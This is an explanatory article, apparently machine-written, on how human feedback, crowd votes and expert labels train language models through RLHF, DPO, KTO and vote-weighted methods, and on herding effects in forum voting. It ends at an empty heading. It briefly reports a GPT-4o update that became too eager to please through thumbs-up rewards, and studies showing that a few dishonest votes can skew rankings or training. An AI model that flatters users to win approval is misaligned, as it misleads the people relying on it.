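# Crowd votes and expert judgements as feedback for training AI

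## What feedback for training is, and who gives it

Feedback for training an AI model is a record of human judgements about the model's answers, which the developer uses to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The judge may be any chatbot user who clicks a thumbs-up button, a contractor paid to label answers, or a specialist whom the developer picked for knowing the subject. The choice of judge matters because the finished model tends to give the kinds of answer its judges rewarded, including those they rewarded by mistake.

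The main technique for using such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and is now used alongside methods that need no human judge. In mathematics and programming, for instance, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Human judgement is still used where no such check exists, for example to decide whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful.

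### From a prompt to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave a model at this stage the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

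*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method that textbooks still treat as standard for that further training. The team, at OpenAI, started from GPT-3, a text predictor whose largest version had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most of the prompts, the questions and instructions that users type in, came from customers trying out earlier models, who saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Forty hired contractors wrote the other prompts. The contractors also wrote good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts.

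The contractors then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label on the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert points out, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces also collect a rating of how much better the preferred answer is, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers often discard this rating before training. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the label marks the less bad one.

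The team used the pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its final stage changed to output a single number instead of text. Training raises the number for the kind of answer the contractors preferred and lowers it for the kind they rejected.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains, the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. If the contractors shared a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the reward model will keep applying it to every new answer it scores.

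Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT series to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Most of these labellers were the same contractors who had supplied the training feedback, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits a model to "a specific group of people" and not to human values in general. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same process three years later, except that training now combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result.

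### The Bradley–Terry formula

A comparison yields a winner, while reinforcement learning needs a score. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns wins and losses between pairs into one score per item. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose a is 2 and b is 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap counts: scores of 12 and 11 give 73% again.

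To train a reward model, the developer starts from the labels people gave and adjusts the model until its scores make those labels as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the human's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if people chose A and about 1.31 if they chose B, so the pairs that the reward model ranks the wrong way round account for most of the adjustment.

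The formula assumes that everyone shares a single scale of quality and that disagreement is noise around it. If 73 of 100 people firmly prefer short answers and 27 firmly prefer long ones, their votes produce the same score gap (about 1) as the votes of 100 undecided people who each pick the short answer 73% of the time. Preferences can also run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce. Lambert lists circular preferences among the ways real judgements depart from theory, but still regards the formula as a useful approximation. That seems fair, as long as scores are read only as summaries of who won.

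### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rests on a piece of algebra. For any way of scoring answers there is a best language model to train, given the penalty on drifting from the start. The relation works in the other direction too: from a language model one can read off the scores for which it would be the best. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the implied score of an answer is

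β × log(probability of the answer under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Put these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and the prompt term cancels, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. What remains involves the language model alone. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with most force on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. On models of up to 6 billion parameters DPO did at least as well as the older route in controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

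DPO still needs preference pairs, which a thumbs-up button does not produce because the user sees one answer and marks it good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for training on such single marks. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and feel losses more strongly. Each training example is a prompt, one answer and one mark, and the method raises or lowers the answer's probability relative to a baseline. When Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer of the good examples.

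They argue that single marks are cheaper, quicker to collect and more plentiful than pairs. This is a strong argument for anyone running a popular chatbot, because it means the public's clicks can be used for training almost as they arrive. But it doesn't establish whether the clicks are good feedback. The experiments tested a training method on existing datasets, and a method that works well with sparse or lopsided marks will learn a bad preference as efficiently as a good one.

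### Who supplies the labels

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies that run chatbots train on feedback from ordinary users as well as from paid annotators. The users' feedback consists of crowd votes, which are unpaid judgements that anyone on a platform may give, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT. OpenAI added these votes as an extra reward signal in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

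Other crowd votes are used to rank models. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and publishes a ranking. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used a public record of about 1.7 million of these votes on 129 models. Evidence from such a ranking applies only partly to training, because the votes have the same form as preference pairs but a bad vote changes a model's rank without changing its behaviour.

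A paid crowd label is a judgement by a hired worker without special knowledge of the subject. OpenAI's 40 contractors for InstructGPT gave labels of this kind. OpenAI used a screening test to choose them for their skill at labelling, not for expertise in the subjects customers might ask about, and it trained them and gave them detailed written instructions.

Writers often describe this middle case as if it were either a crowd or a group of experts. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) describes the same 40 people as hires from "microtasking platforms", which makes them sound like an anonymous crowd. Ouyang and colleagues call them "trained human labelers", which sounds closer to expertise. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The contractors had pay, instructions and supervision, none of which a voter on a public site has, but they lacked the subject knowledge for which a developer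 would hire an expert. A finding about people like them therefore does not necessarily apply to public voters or to experts.

An expert-curated label is a judgement by someone the developer chose for their knowledge of the subject, who follows written instructions and whose work others check. Good public examples are scarce because companies disclose little about how they collect this data. OpenAI's hands-on testing before a release is a partial example. Experienced model designers who thoroughly know the company's written account of how its models should behave spend time with each new model and report what seems wrong. These testers are selected for their expertise and have a written standard, but they judge a whole model for a launch decision, so their verdicts are not training labels.

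Developers buy labels from data vendors. Lambert writes that the buyer and vendor first agree on long instructions full of corner cases, and the vendor then delivers data weekly. The early weeks are mostly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000, and buyers must book work in mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Scale AI, one of these vendors, also helped supply the contractors for InstructGPT, so readers cannot tell from a vendor's name alone whether experts made a dataset.

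The judge is increasingly another AI model. According to Lambert, AI comparisons perform about as well as human ones in academic work, but the leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI comparisons is used to train any current model.

### Reliability, validity, manipulation and capture

Feedback is reliable to the extent that judgements stay the same when other people repeat them, or when the same people repeat them later. In a small test of this, Ouyang and colleagues brought in labellers who had produced none of the training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group.

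Validity is how far a signal tracks the quality it is meant to measure, such as correctness. A signal can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, if every judge prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, their labels are perfectly reliable but misleading about correctness. The agreement between OpenAI's old and new labellers is therefore evidence only of reliability.

Manipulation means covertly giving votes or reviews, against a platform's rules, to change a result. Min and colleagues found in simulations of Arena's rankings that a fairly small number of dishonest votes can be enough, and Hillel and colleagues found the same in experiments on training with user feedback.

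Capture is an interested party's lasting influence over what a feedback signal rewards, gained through permitted means such as money, access or writing the rules. For example, whoever writes the labellers' instructions decides much of what counts as a good answer. That is ordinary management, but it becomes capture when the writer has a stake in the outcome and uses the position to serve it. Crowd votes seem more open to manipulation and expert labels more open to capture, because anyone can join a crowd but only a few people choose the experts. This is a guess based on how the two signals are structured, and the evidence may not support it.

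### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a classic mathematical argument in 1785 for trusting many ordinary judges over a few good ones. His jury theorem concerns a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters err independently of one another and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of error shrinks towards zero. If each voter is instead wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

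The theorem also assumes that there is a correct option. This is true for a sum or a date, but may not be for a choice between two birthday poems. If not, a vote can only measure how many people liked each poem.

Votes may not be independent even when voters cannot see one another's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, which tend to push them towards the same errors. For example, a thousand people who all find fluent prose persuasive are likely to be misled by the same fluent falsehood. Experts can share errors too, because they have often learned from the same teachers and textbooks.

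The two conditions, independence and competence, also conflict. A theorist can restore independence by considering only cases in which the shared influences are the same. But in some of those cases the shared evidence is misleading, and most voters are wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea of an infallible crowd is untenable for this reason, but the milder claim that larger groups tend to do better holds under weaker assumptions. How far that claim applies to upvotes, thumbs ratings and paid comparisons is an empirical question. Later sections test independence where voters can see earlier votes, and competence where crowds and experts judge the same items.

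## How votes are turned into training labels

A question-and-answer site stores a vote total for each answer, but a reward model trains on pairs with a winner and a loser, so developers need a rule for converting totals into pairs. Crowd votes are appealing because a forum holds millions of them, while paid labels are expensive. But a total also depends on how long an answer has been online and how many people saw it. Teams have handled this differently, and their rules can give the same pair of answers opposite labels.

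### Three conversion rules

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made an early attempt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave reward models practice on public data before training them on scarce and expensive labels, a step they called preference model pre-training. Most of the data came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote answers up or down and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. They scored each answer as

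log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted it

An answer with a negative total scored −1, so "upvotes" here must mean votes for minus votes against. For each question, they sampled two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better, which gave 5.8 million training pairs.

Because of the logarithm, each further point takes about twice as many votes as the last. Answers with 45 to 89 votes all score 6, so a lead of 40 votes may not affect the score, whereas an answer with one vote scores higher than an answer with none. Acceptance raises an answer's score about as much as doubling its votes.

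For Reddit, a discussion site, the same team used a simpler rule and treated the comment with more upvotes as the preferred one. This ignores exposure effects, the votes an item gains or loses because of how long and how prominently a site shows it. A comment posted in the first minutes of a popular thread can collect votes all day, while a better one posted that evening reaches few readers.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses the timing of comments as well as their votes to label preferences. Stanford describes it as 385,000 preferences from 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. Each example is a Reddit post that asks for help, with two comments on it. A comment is labelled as better only if it was written after the other one and has a higher score. Stevens (2023) explains in *Predicting Helpful Responses* that the later comment had less visibility, so its higher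 score suggests that the community preferred it.

The rule also discards every pair in which the earlier comment scores higher, including those where it scores higher because it is better. It doesn't remove every exposure effect, either. A later comment can still benefit from a prominent place on the page, or from a few early votes that attract more, an effect that experimenters have measured on real sites. The successor dataset, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange to Reddit and has between one and ten million examples.

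*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later project, used far more votes. It scored each answer by subtracting downvotes from upvotes and counting acceptance as one more upvote. Any two answers to the same question with different scores could form a pair.

### One thread under all three rules

Suppose a question has an accepted answer with 40 upvotes and a rival with 60, and nobody voted against either.

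| Rule | Accepted answer | Rival | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | 5 + 1 = 6 | 6 | None, because the scores tie |
| Stanford, as if this were a Reddit thread | 40 | 60 | Rival better if it came later, otherwise none |
| Wang and colleagues | 41 | 60 | Rival better |

In the top row, log₂(41) is about 5.4, which rounds to 5, and log₂(61) is about 5.9, which rounds to 6. The accepted answer gets one more point for being accepted, so both answers score 6. With five more votes, the accepted answer would score 7 and win under Anthropic's rule, but the rival would still win under Alibaba's rule, by 60 to 46.

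Anthropic's and Alibaba's rules differ in how much weight they give the asker's opinion. The asker knows whether the answer solved the problem, which most voters never find out. But some voters may know the subject better and see that a fix that worked once is bad practice. Anthropic's rule lets one asker outweigh dozens of voters on a popular question, while Alibaba's counts the asker's acceptance only when the answers are almost tied on votes.

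### From forum answers to AI answers

A reward model can learn to predict forum votes fairly well. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) trained a reward model on SHP, and it picked the comment labelled better in 83% of test pairs. The same kind of model reached 79% accuracy on human comparisons of summaries. The researchers then used an SHP reward model for reinforcement learning, and an AI judge preferred the resulting model's answers to a baseline's 63% of the time.

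The 83% shows that the votes follow a pattern, but not that the pattern is worth learning, since a reward model would also score well if Reddit users simply liked long comments. Another difficulty is that people wrote the answers on these forums, while the reward model will eventually have to score answers written by an AI.

In a Microsoft experiment, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues trained a small reward model of about 220 million parameters on Stack Exchange votes (*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, 2023). They had several AI systems answer 500 difficult research questions, and at least three paid annotators compared each pair of answers. The reward model agreed with the annotators' majority only 38.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

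Rosset and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the unfamiliar style of AI answers, noise in the votes, and the lack of irrelevant answers in forum threads. Their later steps help separate these explanations. When they added pairs of a real answer and one from a different question, agreement stayed low, at 34.2%. When they also added pairs written by ChatGPT, with and without evidence from a web search, it rose to 56.5%. The full recipe reached 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%. So the main problem seems to have been that the reward model had not been trained on AI writing, which it could not learn to judge from votes on human answers.

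Askell and colleagues had seen a milder version of the same thing. They replaced the losing Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model, and early training on these pairs prepared reward models better for tests that contained machine-written text. When the later training had only 500 pairs, early training on public data improved models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. Microsoft's model may have been too small to gain much from votes, so its 38.3% is a poor guide to how well a large model would do after training on them.

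### WorldPM

Wang and colleagues tested much larger models. They first compared three forums, Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, by training a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The Stack Exchange model did best on all five test collections. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, it chose the better answer 84% of the time, against 77% for Reddit and 69% for Quora. It predicted votes on Arena correctly 63% of the time, against 55% for Reddit and 60% for Quora.

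These Reddit pairs were not filtered with Stanford's time rule, so the result can't be used to judge SHP. It does suggest that the choice of forum matters a great deal, while the subject seems to matter much less. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board did about as well as one trained on the whole network, even on tests of general conversation.

The team then collected as many pairs as they could from Stack Exchange, about 15 million, and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They tracked the models' errors as the number of pairs grew, and the result depended on what the test required.

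Models of every size got steadily better at rejecting flawed answers, such as a fluent reply with a planted factual error or a well-written one that missed the question. On tests with a checkable answer, in mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve at all. The 7-billion model improved a little on two of these tests and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved on all of them. The 72-billion model's error on the training data also dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences, but that is a guess about its internal workings based on the shape of the error curve.

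More votes did not improve predictions of overall preferences between two answers, whether the votes came from Arena's crowd, GPT-4 or the HelpSteer2 dataset. Wang and colleagues call the HelpSteer2 labels expert annotations, but they also describe the labellers as trained annotators working to guidelines. That would make the labels closer to carefully checked paid crowd labels than to expert-curated ones.

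Style explains part of this. On Stack Exchange, longer answers tend to get more votes, and at first the models gave length too much weight. Early in training they were right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The 57% then rose slowly while the 82% held steady, so the models were gradually learning to rely less on length. Arena voters and GPT-4 put more weight on length and formatting, so a reward model that has stopped doing so will disagree with them more often. Once the researchers corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human judgements, but extra votes still made no difference.

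All of this concerns a reward model's choices between finished answers. The more useful finding for training is that votes helped most where other labels were scarce. The team gave these models a second round of training on ordinary preference labels. With the 7,000 comparisons of HelpSteer2, the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking correct mathematics solutions was 77% if it had first trained on votes and 70% if it had not. With a dataset of about 800,000 pairs, the gain shrank to under 4 points, and on safety tests there was no consistent gain.

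The team also trained two reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one of them after initial training on votes, and used each to train QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model. On the company's internal tests, which rely on an AI judge, the version trained with the votes-based reward model scored higher by between 1 point (open questions) and 8 points (programming). This is better evidence for the value of forum votes than any test of a reward model alone. But the votes only prepared the reward model for its final training on the company's own labels.

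In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to find forum pairs where it disagreed with the voters, and trained new models on those pairs only. The new models picked the correct answer on objective tests about 35% of the time, well below chance. Wang and colleagues argue that developers should keep such pairs because they reflect real human preferences, and filtering them out only makes new models copy the older model's judgements. The pairs may reflect what voters prefer, but these results suggest that they train models to favour incorrect answers. Removing them improved the Quora data a lot and the Stack Exchange data only slightly, perhaps because Stack Exchange's stricter moderation leaves fewer of them.

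### How much the size of a lead should count

Under all three conversion rules a win is a win, whether by one vote or a thousand. Rosset and colleagues wanted a big lead to count for more. Their training penalised the reward model until the winner's score exceeded the loser's by a set margin:

log₁₀(winner's votes / loser's votes)

The margin is about 0.18 for 60 votes against 40, and 2 for 1,000 against 10. They also used only threads with at least one pair in which the winner had 30% more votes than the loser.

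Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, build the vote counts into DPO, which trains on pairs without a reward model. Ordinary DPO treats the label as certain, so the target probability that the winner is better is 1. Vote-based preference optimisation, or VPO, uses this target instead:

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the two answers, and c is a constant, which Cho and colleagues set to 1. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. Before any votes arrive, every possible level of preference between the two answers is equally likely. Each vote changes how likely each level is, and the formula gives the average level, weighted by those probabilities. With no votes, it gives one half.

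The paper's example is a Reddit thread about halving the sugar in a cheesecake, with comments that received 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. The target is 0.91 when the comment with 101 votes is compared with the one with 9, and 0.52 when the comment with 15 is compared with the one with 14. Ordinary DPO would treat both as certain wins. For the accepted answer with 40 votes and its rival with 60, the target would be 0.60 in the rival's favour.

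A target probability below 1 also limits how far training pushes the two answers' scores apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.91 corresponds to a score gap of about 2.3, and 0.52 to a gap of less than 0.1. Ordinary DPO uses a target of 1, which corresponds to an infinite gap, so it keeps pushing the scores apart. The model can then drift far from its starting point and begin to produce rambling or repetitive text.

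Cho and colleagues tested VPO on SHP, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. On general prompts, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with ordinary DPO beat its starting point only 33% of the time, which means that training had made it worse. With VPO it won 55% of the time. A cruder method, which ignores the votes and softens every label by the same amount, won 52%. On a smaller model, VPO's advantage over ordinary DPO was about one percentage point, within the margin of error. Most of the benefit seems to come from treating the labels as uncertain, and only a little from using the votes to estimate how uncertain each label is.

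The vote counts may not contain much more information. The formula treats 60 votes against 40 as if 100 people had compared the two answers, but forum readers vote on each answer separately and may have seen only one. SHP also records net scores, so a comment with 500 upvotes and 440 downvotes looks the same as one with 60 upvotes and no downvotes, even though VPO is meant to detect comments that divide readers.

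Wang and colleagues found that the size of the vote lead hardly matters. They sorted Stack Exchange pairs into leads of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more votes, and models trained on each group did about equally well overall. The closest pairs gave the worst result on RewardBench (80%, against 84% to 86% for the others) but the best on another test. This conflicts with VPO less than it appears to, because most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than 10 votes. A lead of one therefore often means 2 votes against 1, which is twice as many, while 15 against 14 is nearly a tie. With hundreds of thousands of pairs, random errors in close contests also tend to cancel out. This does not happen with errors that all lean the same way, such as a taste for long answers, and they can't be detected from the size of the lead.

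### Thumbs and side-by-side votes

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chatbot rates one answer without comparing it to another. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, described earlier, can train on such ratings directly. Another option is to adapt a method from Askell and colleagues, who split each forum pair into two judgements of single answers. If A beat B, the reward model learned to score A higher when it was tagged "good" than when it was tagged "bad", and to do the reverse for B. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down already marks a single answer as good or bad, so a developer could use it to train a reward model in the same way.

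The split improved accuracy in later training by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained on full rankings learns the forum's ranking too rigidly and then has to unlearn it. To test this, they trained models on made-up symbols in a scrambled order and then taught them the true order. Models trained on more scrambled orders learned the true order more slowly, and beyond a certain point they did worse than models with no earlier training. Training on forum votes could cause the same problem if voters' priorities differed enough from the developer's.

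A thumbs-up on a single answer can reflect the prompt as well as the answer's quality. A reader may like a mediocre birthday poem but not an honest answer about a bad diagnosis, so a model trained on these votes could learn to favour cheerful subjects or cheerful replies. Comparing two answers to the same prompt controls for the prompt, because an easy or hopeless request affects both answers equally.

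A side-by-side vote needs almost no conversion because it is already a preference pair. Both answers also appear together, so neither has the head start that early comments have on a forum. Askell and colleagues showed people two replies, usually asked them to choose the more helpful and honest one, and used the same interface to compare models and collect training feedback. Arena's votes could also serve both purposes, though companies have unequal access to them.

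The weakness is that each label usually rests on one person's choice, while a Stack Exchange total may combine dozens of votes. VPO's formula would turn a single vote into a target probability of only two-thirds. In an Arena example given by Wang and colleagues, a user asked for a proof or disproof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. One model gave a false proof. The other disproved the claim by noting that 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The voter chose the false proof. On a ranking site, that vote takes one point from a good model, but as a training label it would push a reward model towards favouring confident but incorrect mathematics.

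### What laboratories do now

In 2025, OpenAI and Alibaba both described training on crowd votes, OpenAI for the GPT-4o update it withdrew and Alibaba in the experiment with QwQ-32B. Neither account shows whether the leading models of late 2026 were trained on votes.

Wang and colleagues describe a change in how developers use reward models in general. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks now supply most of the reward, and systems that look up sources increasingly judge factual accuracy. Developers still need reward models for qualities such as tone or taste, which nobody can write a rule for. This is a problem for forum votes, because in WorldPM extra votes improved the judgement of correctness, which developers can increasingly check by other means, but did not improve the prediction of overall preferences, which still requires people. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress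 on overall preferences depends more on better ways of collecting labels than on more votes. They also argue that models will understand human preferences only when developers stop relying on conscious labelling and learn from people's natural choices, but their results support this claim less well than the first.

Other research reduces the number of human judgements a developer needs. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small language model on 20% to 30% of a set of human labels and had it label the rest. They then weighted each new pair by the small model's confidence, much as VPO weights a pair by its votes. A larger model trained this way did better than one trained on all the human labels. However, they measured success by another reward model's score, not human opinion, and the labels came from existing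 preference datasets, not public votes. If the result holds more widely, a developer could buy a few thousand careful labels and have a small model extend them, and the large number of free votes would be a weaker reason to use them.

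## Herding and the effect of early votes

A forum total of 60 represents 60 independent opinions only if each voter judged alone. Most forums, however, show the current score beside each answer and sort answers by it, so an early vote can influence later ones in two ways. Readers may think better of an answer because others liked it, which is herding, or they may be more likely to see it because it ranks higher, which is an exposure effect. The two effects need different remedies, but final scores alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

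Researchers have studied herding by casting random votes on live sites and by running the same contest several times. They measured scores, downloads and rankings, and did not train AI models on the results. The findings are relevant to training because herding affects the votes that developers turn into labels.

### Information cascades

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how sensible people can herd, in a process they called an informational cascade. In their model, people choose in turn between two options, one of which is better. Each person has a private hunch that is right with some fixed probability, say 70%, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hunches.

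Suppose the first two people have hunches for A and choose A. The third has a hunch for B, but there are now two hunches for A and one for B, so the third person's best guess is also A. The fourth learns nothing from the choice of the third person, who would have chosen A with either hunch. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also chooses A, as does everyone afterwards.

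Suppose also that anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own hunch. Two opposite choices then cancel out and the process starts again. The first two people are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so the crowd eventually settles on the worse option with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. Adding more people doesn't reduce this. If 100 people with equally accurate hunches voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would almost never be wrong, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

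Unlike the people in the model, forum voters can read the answer before voting, can abstain, and aren't rewarded for being right. The model shows that visible votes can remove the benefit of having a large crowd, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

### A random first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran the best-known experiment, on a news site where readers comment on stories and vote on the comments. According to MIT News, they could not name the site but compared it to Reddit. Over five months they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments an upvote, a downvote or nothing. Because of the random assignment, the three groups were equally good on average, and later differences between them came from the assigned vote.

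The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than someone who saw a comment that had been left alone. Upvoted comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Readers did not correct for the artificial upvote by voting these comments down, according to a passage of the study quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Meta*.

Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway* gives the totals as more than 10 million views and 308,000 votes, or about three votes per comment. The 25% gain therefore averaged less than one vote. The experiment is good evidence about items that few people vote on, but it can't show whether a popular answer with hundreds of votes would also gain 25%.

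Downvotes had a different effect. Some readers followed them, but others upvoted the comment, apparently to correct the downvote. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two reactions cancelled out in the final scores.

An upvote might also have raised scores by attracting people who vote generously anyway. The researchers could check this because they observed the same users voting on many comments. Taylor reports little sign that the false votes attracted different kinds of voters, but the share of upvotes changed within groups of similar voters, so at least some people seem to have changed their opinion. The site also listed comments by time, not score, so an upvote didn't move a comment up the page. This makes the experiment the clearest evidence of herding as distinct from exposure.

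Herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, general news or "fun". Technical forums, which supply much of the vote data used in training, may therefore be less prone to it. However, each topic had only a fraction of the comments, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Visible disagreement can also raise the number of reactions to a post. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, randomly varied the comments under a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached about a million people in the United States. Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and link clicks by 15% to 43%, while supportive comments had little effect. The study varied comments, not votes, but it suggests that a count of reactions can be a poor measure of approval, because some of them may come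 from an argument under the post.

### Reddit posts and comments

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar experiment, run on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program found the newest post on the site and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. It voted either immediately or after a delay of up to an hour. The program recorded the post's score four days later, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

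Across 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5%. Upvoted posts were also about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points.

These averages need careful interpretation because most posts end with two points or fewer, while a few get thousands and dominate the average. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) report that an upvote left the median post at 2 points, while a downvote lowered it to 1. The 11% gain therefore comes from higher-scoring posts. Both effects on posts remained when Glenski and Weninger excluded the top 1% of posts, and when they used tests that compare only the order of the scores.

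In a parallel experiment on comments, a downvote cut the final score by 37% on average. The effect of an upvote is unclear because average scores did not rise significantly, even without the top 1%, but rank-based tests did find a difference.

The comment counts reported for the comment experiment look wrong, which is a worse problem than skewed scores. The paper reports 128,316 comments in the introduction and 96,486 in the methods section. The difference of 31,830 is exactly the number of downvoted comments, so the larger figure probably counts them twice. The smaller figure is also odd, because the program was supposed to choose each treatment with equal probability. That should have put about 32,200 comments in each group, give or take a few hundred, but the paper reports 35,704 upvoted comments and only 28,952 untouched ones.

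Chance could not plausibly produce such a gap. Either the program did not assign comments evenly or more comments dropped out of some groups than others. If the missing comments differed from the rest, the groups were no longer comparable, and the 37% could be too high or too low. The largest and smallest groups of posts differ by only about 430 posts, so the results for posts are more trustworthy.

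### Why downvotes lasted on Reddit

Glenski and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it was unclear why they disagreed with Muchnik and colleagues. A year later, Glenski and Weninger stressed how Reddit ranks content. A downvoted item sinks, and the people who might have corrected the vote never see it. Reddit also showed only 200 comments by default, so in a long thread a single downvote might hide a new comment.

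A formula that Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives for Reddit at about that time shows how much one vote could do. Within each topic, the site sorted posts by

log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) − age in minutes / 750

A new post starts with one point, from its author. A second point adds 0.30 to the logarithm, which offsets 226 minutes of age. Going from 100 points to 101 offsets about three minutes. A vote therefore offsets about 70 times as much age for a new post as for one with 100 points. This may explain why Glenski and Weninger's delays made little difference to posts. After an hour most posts still had only a point or two, so a delayed vote moved them nearly as far as an immediate one.

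The two sites also differed in their social ties. Users of the first had friends and enemies there, which affected their votes. The sociologist Duncan Watts told MIT News that friends tended to counter negative votes. Reddit users were mostly strangers to one another. In Glenski and Weninger's data, more than 99.9% of comments were replies to someone the commenter had never answered before.

No experiment has varied ranking and friendship separately, so either could be the cause. Ranking seems the better explanation, because a friend can only correct a vote on something that is still visible, and other evidence shows that visibility alone can make a very large difference.

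### Exposure without a difference in score

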